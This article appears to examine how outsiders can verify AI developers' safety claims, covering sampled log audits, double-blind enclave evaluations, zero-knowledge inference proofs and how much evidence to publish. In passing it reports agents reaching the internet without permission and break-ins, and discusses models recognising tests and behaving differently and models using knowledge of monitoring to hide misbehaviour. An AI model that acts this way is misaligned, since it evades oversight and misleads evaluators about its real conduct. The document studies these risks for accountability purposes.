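An auditor can then check a random sample. Suppose a developer commits to 10,000 logs of its model's work inside the company, and 5% of them contain a problem that nobody reported. The auditor asks for 60 logs. The chance that all 60 are clean is about 0.95^60, or 5%, so the auditor finds at least one problem with probability

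1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The auditor has read only 0.6% of the logs. Rarer problems need larger samples:

| Share of records with a problem | Chance that a sample of 60 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

This assumes that the auditor recognises a problem on reading it, that the company hands over every record in the sample, and that the company couldn't predict the sample when it made the commitment. An auditor can ensure the last of these by using numbers from a public lottery held after the commitment to choose the sample.

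The most doubtful assumption is that the records are complete. If the company deletes the 500 bad logs before committing to the rest, no sample will include one. A fingerprint also can't show that a record was true when written. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend combining random sampling with methods that could reveal missing records, such as whistleblower protections and bounties, and compute accounting, which tracks what a company used its processors for.

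Sampling is a poor way to find a rare event such as the alert that OpenAI's monitoring tool raised on 27 June. If that alert were in one log out of 10,000, a sample of 60 would have a 0.6% chance of including it. A commitment could still help in court. If OpenAI had published a fingerprint of its logs at the end of June, California could now confirm that nobody had edited them since.

### Secret questions meet a secret model

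Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because questions that a developer sees may leak into its training data and spoil the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. An evaluator could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers, but developers rarely let the weights of a leading model leave the company.

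Secure hardware lets the questions and the model meet where neither side can see the other's secret. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. A test runs as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software, and one of them rents the enclave. The only extra power this gives the renter is to switch it off.
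2. The enclave fingerprints each layer of software as it loads. The chip signs the result with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to. Most of the software is public, so either side can rebuild it and recompute them.
4. The developer sends the model's weights to the enclave and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted.
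5. The enclave runs the test, releases the overall score and shuts down.

Each side may also want to hide some of its code, but the other side would normally insist on reading that code in case it secretly sends data out. Trask and colleagues let a party hide part of its code if that part uses only operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of those operations can send anything out of the enclave.

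OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for such tests, first tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Neither side risked a real secret, because GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and the participants spent most of the remaining time agreeing on what to run.

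In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum) announced the first test with real secrets. AVERI, the institute where Miles Brundage works, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished questions from MLCommons, a consortium that runs benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the replies. Running the tests in an enclave added less than 5% to the computing cost.

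The evaluators still had to trust the chip makers to keep Google out of the enclave. An enclave's protection is supposed to fail only if the cloud company and the chip maker work together, and in this pilot Google owned both the model and the cloud.

Enclaves also have flaws. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves using physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment. An attacker with the right key could sign a false report about which software was running. A cloud company has physical access to its servers, so an evaluator that seriously distrusts the company should use servers owned by someone else.

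The pilot used one processor and a small model that was more than a year old. A leading model needs many processors working together, and Trask and colleagues warned after the 2024 test that the timing of messages between processors could leak information about the model. Also, if only the score is released, nobody can reread the replies to check the grader. The two sides could agree in advance to release a random sample of replies to the evaluator.

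### Proving which model answered

An enclave can show which software ran, but the developer supplies the weights and could load a more cautious version of the model than the one it sells. To rule this out, evaluators need evidence that the model they tested is the one customers use.

A zero-knowledge proof cryptographically proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is "the model with this fingerprint produced this reply." In a typical design, the developer rewrites all the billions of additions and multiplications that produced the reply as polynomials, which are sums of powers of *x*. Any mistake or substitution gives a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so someone who compares them at one point chosen at random from 10^18 has at most a 1 in 10^15 chance of missing the difference.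 The developer also mixes in random numbers so the values it reveals give away nothing about the weights.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that does this for a model with 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick, not on Claude. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, describes two phases. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, which takes about 39 minutes to make and covers about 16 million requests. For each request, the developer then makes a proof that those weights produced the reply.

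A FlashProve proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) takes up about 19 megabytes. Checking one takes about 17 seconds on ordinary processors, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The checker doesn't need the weights. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when it handles 24 requests together.

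Academic systems have mostly handled much smaller models. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports benchmarks on GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, and on an even smaller model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) times several sizes of GPT-2 using DeepProve, a system that Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues introduced in *DeepProve* (2026) to cover every token of a reply. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives times for an older system, zkLLM. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is about proving how a developer trained a model. The tests used different hardware, so the times below are only a rough guide:

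| System | Model | What the proof covered | Time to make it |
|---|---|---|---:|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small (about 125 million parameters) | 16 tokens | 104 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large (about 770 million) | 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 (7 billion) | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | Largest model tested (13 billion) | A training check on 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
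| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | A request of 1,024 tokens | 59 seconds alone, 9 in a batch |

FlashProve is fast partly because the computation it needs depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token, and Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its total.

According to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), the best zero-knowledge proofs in February took thousands of times as much computing as running the model. FlashProve has cut this to between 72 and 94 times, which is still far too much for a company to prove every reply it sends to customers. But a safety test involves far fewer replies. At FlashProve's speed, a developer could prove all 1,000 replies in the invented refusal test in about two and a half hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, which rents for a few dollars an hour. An evaluator could check the proofs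 in under five hours. Proving a larger model's replies would cost more, but probably still little compared with the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate for even a basic audit.

Random sampling could extend the check to the replies that customers get. FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has answered, so a customer could demand a proof after receiving a reply. If a developer secretly used another model for 5% of replies, demanding proofs for 60 randomly chosen replies would catch it about 95% of the time. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add 7% to 9% to the developer's computing bill.

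Companies have their own reasons to want such proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions that the proofs could protect a developer against insiders who tamper with its model.

FlashProve isn't ready to check safety claims in this way. Anthropic called it "intermediate progress", and 1,024 tokens is too few to cover an agent that works for hours. The proof covers the model's weights but not a separate filter, unless the developer also commits to the filter and proves its output.

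Anthropic also doesn't promise that the technical paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code all describe exactly the same system, though the team wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean that agreed with the fast one on every test proof. Someone still has to read the formal statements to judge whether they guarantee what outsiders need, as with the mathematical proofs in OpenAI's October release.

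*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster method that gives up some secrecy. The developer commits to every intermediate number in the calculation, then reveals the numbers and model weights used in a small part of it. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how different models behave, as well as on cryptography.

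### Approved questions only

Outsiders sometimes need more than a model's replies. They may want to see its internal activity, change its training or search the data it was trained on. Structured access lets them do some of this through an interface. A researcher submits a program, the owner approves it, and the program runs on the secret model or data. The researcher gets only the output that the owner has agreed to release.

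OpenMined tried this kind of checking on social media before AI models. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 project in which outside researchers studied figures on what people watched on Dailymotion, a French video site, without seeing the underlying data. OpenMined ran similar projects with Twitter and LinkedIn. It later worked with the research group EleutherAI, which let outsiders run their own queries on a language model's unpublished training data.

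The same approach could measure how much a company's training data overlaps with its tests, which no company in the transparency index adequately disclosed. An evaluator could submit a program that searches the data for 500 test questions and returns only the number it finds. If it finds 400, readers know the company's score on that test is unreliable, and the company has revealed only that number about its data.

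A researcher can learn more from several such numbers than from one. If they search for 500 questions and then for 499 of them, the difference between the two results shows whether the omitted question is in the data. Owners therefore have to limit related queries or make the answers slightly less exact. The evaluator also risks exposing its questions, because the owner can read them in the submitted program unless the search runs in an enclave.

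Ordinary structured access can't prove a claim to an evaluator who suspects the owner of lying, because the owner runs the computers and could run the program on a cleaned-up dataset. To detect a later substitution, the evaluator needs either secure hardware or a fingerprint of the data taken before the request.

People who work on access use terms such as "grey-box" to mean different things. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends one set of definitions for black-box, grey-box and white-box access. These levels run roughly from asking the model questions, which is enough for a refusal test, to inspecting its internals.

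*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a conference paper, proposes a system for white-box evaluations inside an enclave. It would give evaluators measurements of a model's internal activity without its raw weights, and would limit how much information could leave. The secure hardware is ready, but developers and evaluators still have to build and test the part that takes the measurements.

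### What a valid proof leaves open

These methods are good at checking whether a reported number is true, which is the first of the three checks that people call verification. They could already have reduced how much readers of METR's November assessment had to take on trust. Anthropic could have committed to the weights of its unreleased models and had their benchmark scores measured in an enclave. It could also have committed to its computing records and let a second evaluator sample them, including for the abandoned check on how it divides its computing power. But no proof could establish that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, because that figure is a judgment.

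Whether a test measures danger is also a matter of judgment. A proof that a model refused 990 of 1,000 questions can be valid even if the questions are useless. Secure hardware can make poor questions harder to catch, because it hides them from the developer's biologists, who might have noticed the problem. An evaluator could instead show the questions to independent biologists under a confidentiality agreement.

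A proof also doesn't show that a model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Even with identical weights, the model may recognise a test from the questions. Suppose it recognises 90% of an evaluator's questions as tests and refuses them all, but answers half of the harmful requests it takes to be real. It would answer 5% of the questions in the test and 50% of the same kind of request from real users. Hiding the questions from the developer doesn't help, since the model still has to read them. Evaluators can make their questions look more like ordinary requests, but they can't prove that the model didn't recognise the test.

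The third check, whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, depends on facts that aren't in the proof, including which other models the company has. A proof about one set of weights can't rule out another set that the company has never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits at the second of their four assurance levels could miss undisclosed training runs and secret "shadow" systems.

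Their third level would use compute accounting to find large hidden runs, and the fourth would add signed reports from the hardware to find fairly small ones. They consider neither level feasible yet. Suppose a company has 10,000 processors and can account for 97% of their time over a month. The missing 3% is 216,000 processor-hours, which is too little to train a leading model from scratch but far more than the company needs to train an existing model to stop refusing requests.

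## How much of the evidence needs to be public?

People need to debate judgments such as METR's about what caused Anthropic's acceleration, but only Anthropic and METR have seen enough of the evidence to do so properly. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks many more people need to see that evidence.

### Cotra's argument for publishing

In September 2026, people in the industry were discussing how evaluators could verify companies' promises to slow down. Cotra thought this was premature because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. An evaluator can check "the model refuses 99% of these requests", but not "our models are under control", because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. No company's public claims cover all the important questions.

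Cotra therefore wants evaluators to produce more evidence before anyone worries about verifying claims. They would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and testing them in many ways. They would also aim for what she calls evidence transparency, publishing as much of the evidence behind a conclusion as possible. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could form their own views on the difficult scientific questions.

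Cotra expects rival developers to benefit from public evidence because they could copy safety methods that work. Competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to share details in private, so they learn about each other mostly from public documents. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter American developers from sharing safety information even when sharing is clearly beneficial. But this is a reason to show the evidence to rivals, not to everyone. If Congress protected such cooperation from antitrust law, private sharing might provide much of this benefit. Cotra says people have tried private sharing and found it very difficult, though she doesn't describe the attempts.

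Her argument about outside scientists is stronger, because a private channel between companies would leave them out. They would suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else, but they gain much less than company employees from going faster, so they might accept different trade-offs between safety and speed. They also struggle to take part in the discussion now because they know so much less.

Even well-informed people seem to have underestimated how much AI speeds up research because they lacked internal data. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in late September, and METR estimated about two times in November. These figures may not all measure the same thing.

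Publishing evidence would also expose weak evaluators. Suppose one evaluator spends weeks in a company's logs, another reads a summary, and both report that the company's risk is low. If the reports contain only that verdict, nobody can tell which evaluator was thorough, so a company can safely hire the lenient one. A body that audits evaluators could catch this in private, but no such body exists for AI yet.

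Cotra accepts that staff shortages and redactions will keep evaluators from publishing everything. She considers METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in a fairly good example, and says a careful reader can interpret it about as well as she can. Careful readers can't do the same with the November assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published a proposal called Plan A. It would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The United States and China would jointly regulate the most advanced AI. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project listed "total research transparency"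 second among the plan's principles, after buying time.

Under total research transparency, the public could see nearly everything a company's own researchers can see, including training code, model designs and experimental results. Anyone could also pay to run the same experiments. Model weights would stay secret, even from the researchers. To make the weights hard to steal, the research data centres would send out only about one megabyte per second, and a public database would keep a copy of everything sent. A thief using the entire allowance would need about 12 days to copy a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each.

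Making all research public would change what companies want to research as well as what outsiders can check. For example, a model that reasons in strings of numbers instead of words might be more capable, but it would be much harder to monitor. Each company has a reason to work on such a model in case its rivals are doing so. If all research were public, a company could see that its rivals weren't working on one, and it would have to share any advantage it found.

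The main drawback of publishing is that secret projects could copy the published methods. The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. If researchers and auditors instead worked inside a secure area and released only redacted reports, it guesses that about 47% would leak, because researchers would still go home with ideas in their heads. Keeping everyone inside would cut the leakage to about 14%. These are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. If they are about right, full publication would leak only 20 percentage points more than redacted reports.

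However, a government could relax redactions later, while it could never take back a published method that somebody might use to make an existing open-weight model dangerous. The plan's designers also concede that companies might avoid potentially embarrassing tests if they couldn't hide the results.

### What Cotra thinks of Plan A

Cotra (2026) welcomed the idea in *Total research transparency would be nice*, soon after working on METR's spring report about four developers. METR had to plan its argument about risk in advance, because every question it sent the companies needed an obvious link to that risk. It could ask whether their models reasoned in something other than readable language, and all four companies said they didn't, but it couldn't ask for a detailed description of their training, which might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this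 to inspecting a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the information. Once the redactions were settled and the group could talk to more of their peers, they heard many considerations they had missed. This is first-hand evidence that a small audience overlooks things, though Cotra doesn't say whether any of the new points changed a conclusion.

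Cotra also thinks total transparency would make rules easier to enforce. Anyone could see whether a company was following them, and researchers at competing companies would have the expertise and the incentive to object if it wasn't.

She still calls the plan "a very tall order" because it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system built on outside auditors, though this would make it harder for people to know whether they could trust powerful AI systems.

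Plan A is also a poor guide for a company acting alone. If four companies each publish a secret, each gives away one and receives three, but a company that publishes alone receives nothing in return. Even under a binding agreement, the leading company would give up more than the others because its secrets are worth the most.

### The case for keeping evidence private

A rival can benefit from evidence that contains no instructions. Suppose ten research directions look equally promising, only one of them works, and each costs $50 million to test. A rival that tries them in random order will pay for 4.5 failures on average, or $225 million, before it finds the right one. A sentence in an evaluator's report that reveals which direction works could save it that money and months of work. Evidence of a large speed-up could also help it persuade investors to pay for more computers. Someone who thinks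 AI is already advancing too fast to control should take these effects seriously, particularly if the rival is less careful.

Attackers could use published details of filters and monitoring to get past them. Developers also train models on public text, so future models may learn these details, and a model that has exact information about how its developer monitors it could hide misbehaviour more easily.

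Forcing companies to publish could also weaken their incentive to invest in safety. If a company had to give competitors a method for keeping agents under control that cost $100 million to develop, it might prefer to wait for somebody else to pay for one. This objection is weaker for research on catastrophic risks, which seldom wins customers anyway. It also applies much more to methods than to measurements, since a company can disclose how often a safeguard fails without losing its investment in the safeguard.

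People who worry about speeding up AI development differ on what should be kept secret. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* favours sharing what models can and can't do, despite the risk of speeding up the field. A developer could do this and still withhold the training method that gave a model its abilities.

### Is acceleration a public reason or a commercial one?

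Anthropic's reason for its November redactions was that the material could speed up rivals. Preventing that could serve the public interest, Anthropic's commercial interest or both. Suppose the leading company's best model scores 100 on some ability scale and its rival's scores 70, and both improve by 10 points a month. If a published method gives the rival a one-time boost of 20 points, the gap shrinks from three months to one. The world's most capable model is no more capable than before, so most of the immediate loss is commercial. The public loses if the rival is careless with its better model, or if the leader cuts back on testing to stay ahead.

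If the method instead lets the rival improve by 15 points a month, the rival overtakes the leader after six months. From then on, the best model improves 50% faster than it otherwise would have. Anyone who wants AI to slow down then has a reason to want the method kept secret, regardless of who profits.

A company's behaviour elsewhere gives some idea of why it keeps a method secret. If it refused to share the method with a rival that had accepted equally strict safety limits, its reason would be mainly commercial. If its reason is safety, it should also be willing to withhold information that helps its own sales. Anthropic has already announced a large rise in the code its contributors merge, so rivals can already infer that AI can speed up their work. Anthropic therefore can't easily argue that the size of the effect has to stay secret, though it could still have a good reason to withhold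 the method.

The people best qualified to judge these claims mostly have a conflict of interest or can't be consulted. The company knows what the information is worth but gains from secrecy. Researchers at rival companies know what would help them, but asking them would reveal the secret. METR saw the material and understood it, but it depends on Anthropic for future access. Researchers who have recently left the industry might be the best judges, if they had sold their shares.

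### Five possible audiences

A company doesn't have to choose between telling nobody and telling everyone. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, and each audience is good at catching different errors:

| Audience | Errors it can catch | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators only | Wrong figures, and doubts that the company left out of its public version | Anything the evaluator stores, through theft or staff who change jobs |
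| Regulators | Broken rules, and figures that don't fit what other companies report | The same, and whatever officials pass to other parts of government |
| Rival companies | Safety methods that fail on another company's models | Research plans and weaknesses, to the people best able to exploit them |
| Vetted scientists | Bad statistics, bad biology and unsupported conclusions | Hazardous details, with more risk for each person added |
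| Everyone | Errors that nobody thought to look for, and lenient evaluators | Everything published, permanently |

Rival companies can already share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell what members must share or what happens if they don't.

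Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* proposes three tiers for information about tests of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Some information would be public, some would be shared with trusted networks of experts, and some would stay private. This suits dangerous test questions, because a few biologists can judge them without everyone reading them. But the companies drew up the tiers through their own forum, and a company that sorts its own findings could put an embarrassing one in the private tier.

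The Frontier Model Forum (2026) also argues that voluntary channels are generally better than formal incident reports for near misses and early warning signs. For example, OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs in May and June 2026. If OpenAI had told the other members that its agents were reaching the internet without permission, Google might have searched its own logs earlier and found Gemini's break-ins. But neither the public nor developers outside the Forum would have received the warning.

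Cotra's expectation that competitors will call each other out may not hold inside a private forum. Each company would like to expose a careless rival, but all of them might prefer to avoid a scandal that led to stricter laws. Google DeepMind reportedly blocked a paper on ChatGPT's flaws, which would be an example of such restraint.

### One measurement, five audiences

The hypothetical company discussed earlier estimates its research speed-up at 1.9, with a standard error of 0.3. Its file contains the scores of its unreleased models, a history of its research computing, a staff survey, and an analysis of what might stop the speed-up.

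Evaluators can check the company's summary against the file, as METR did with Anthropic's August report. A small team should leak few secrets, although METR's two security incidents in 2026 show that attackers are interested. But, as Cotra described, a small group can miss an interpretation that other experts would think of at once.

**Regulators** can compare several companies' files. If one company reports a speed-up of 1.9 and another reports 1.4, a regulator could find out whether the second company sped up less or only measures differently. Legislators can demand evidence from a company that doesn't want to share it, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. But officials who learn that AI research has doubled in speed may decide to join the race instead of slowing it.

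**Rival companies** could help explain why METR's estimate fell when it included other developers' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks, and rivals could test this by sharing their unreleased models' scores. They don't need the analysis of bottlenecks for this test, and that analysis is the part of the file that would help them most as competitors, because it shows where more spending would pay off.

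**Vetted scientists** could examine the survey, the statistics and the company's reasoning about causes. An economist with access to the history of research computing could probably narrow the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli over how much to credit AI. It is hard to make the group large enough to be useful without making a leak too likely. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking the file in a year, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten members and 40% with fifty.

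**Everyone else** mainly needs the estimate, its uncertainty and the method. Cotra worked out from published text alone that Anthropic had crossed its own safety threshold. Published estimates lose detail as they spread. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year ago, but left out METR's wide margin of error and its restriction to well-specified tasks. Anyone can correct such omissions when the full estimate is public.

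The parts of the file therefore call for different treatment:

| Part of the file | Who should see it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The speed-up, its uncertainty and how the company measured it | Everyone | At once |
| Survey questions and totals | Everyone | At once |
| Growth in research computing | Everyone | After a few months |
| Scores of unreleased models | Evaluators, regulators and rivals, then everyone | At once, then on a fixed date |
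| Analysis of bottlenecks and new methods | Evaluators, regulators and a few vetted scientists | At once |

### Delay

Delayed publication works much better for methods than for warnings. A rival gains little from the publication of a training method it has already worked out for itself, but the public needs to hear about a dangerous ability before someone misuses it. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that companies should disclose new capabilities closer to when they notice them, so that people can prepare.

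The right delay before publishing evidence gets shorter as AI progress speeds up. Anthropic's August risk report described the situation as of a month earlier, and Mowshowitz remarks that such a gap would have seemed fine a year before but now seems long. If progress has doubled in speed, as much now happens in six months as once happened in a year. Companies can then publish their methods sooner, because a method that is six months old is worth less to a rival than it used to be. Warnings also become less useful to everyone else after the same delay.

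A company should set the publication date when it withholds the material, because it can always find a reason to wait longer. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly, and the deadline puts pressure on the company to act. A company could also publish a cryptographic hash of the file when it withholds it.

### Ranges and indexes

A company can publish a range instead of an exact figure and still tell readers what they need to know, but the range has to include the company's uncertainty. In the example above, "between 1.5 and 2" would accurately describe the central estimate but hide the chance of a higher figure. The company could instead publish the chance for each range: 9% below 1.5, 54% between 1.5 and 2, and 37% above 2. No rival could build a better model from those three numbers. Somebody other than the company should choose the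 ranges in advance, or the company could pick boundaries that put a bad result in a reassuring range.

An index works better for computing power. The company could set its research computing in October 2025 at 100 and publish only the changes. In Tadepalli's model, progress depends on research computing raised to the power 0.45, so an increase from 100 to 140 would by itself make progress about 16% faster, and an increase to 250 would make it 51% faster. If the pace had doubled, extra computing could explain only a small part of the increase in the first case and about half in the second. Readers could then check METR's finding that computing growth was not the cause. A rival would learn how fast the company's computing had grown, but not how many processors it owned or what they were used for.

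### A referee for redactions

When an evaluator and a company disagree about a redaction, the company currently wins. They could agree in their contract to send such disputes to a neutral referee, who would read the passage, hear both sides and decide within, say, two weeks. The referee could order the company to publish the passage immediately or on a fixed date, or to publish a range instead of an exact figure. If the passage had to stay secret, the referee could write a description of what was missing and why.

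The United States has used a similar arrangement for government secrets since the 1990s. Someone who fails to get a document declassified can eventually appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. The panel has released at least part of the material in most cases it has decided. That suggests the agencies were withholding too much, although people presumably appeal only the cases they think they can win.

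A referee for AI safety claims would have to know enough about training to judge whether publishing a passage would save a rival a week or a year of work. Former industry researchers could do this if a common fund paid them and they held no shares in any developer. The referee could also check old decisions. If a company said a passage would help rivals, but it later turns out that everyone in the field already knew the method, the referee should be more skeptical of that company's next request.

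A referee can rule only on evidence that the company has already shown to an evaluator. A company that expects to lose these disputes may refuse to show the evaluator its sensitive files. A contract could reduce this risk by limiting the referee's power to categories agreed in advance, such as safety measurements, and leaving decisions about training methods to the company.
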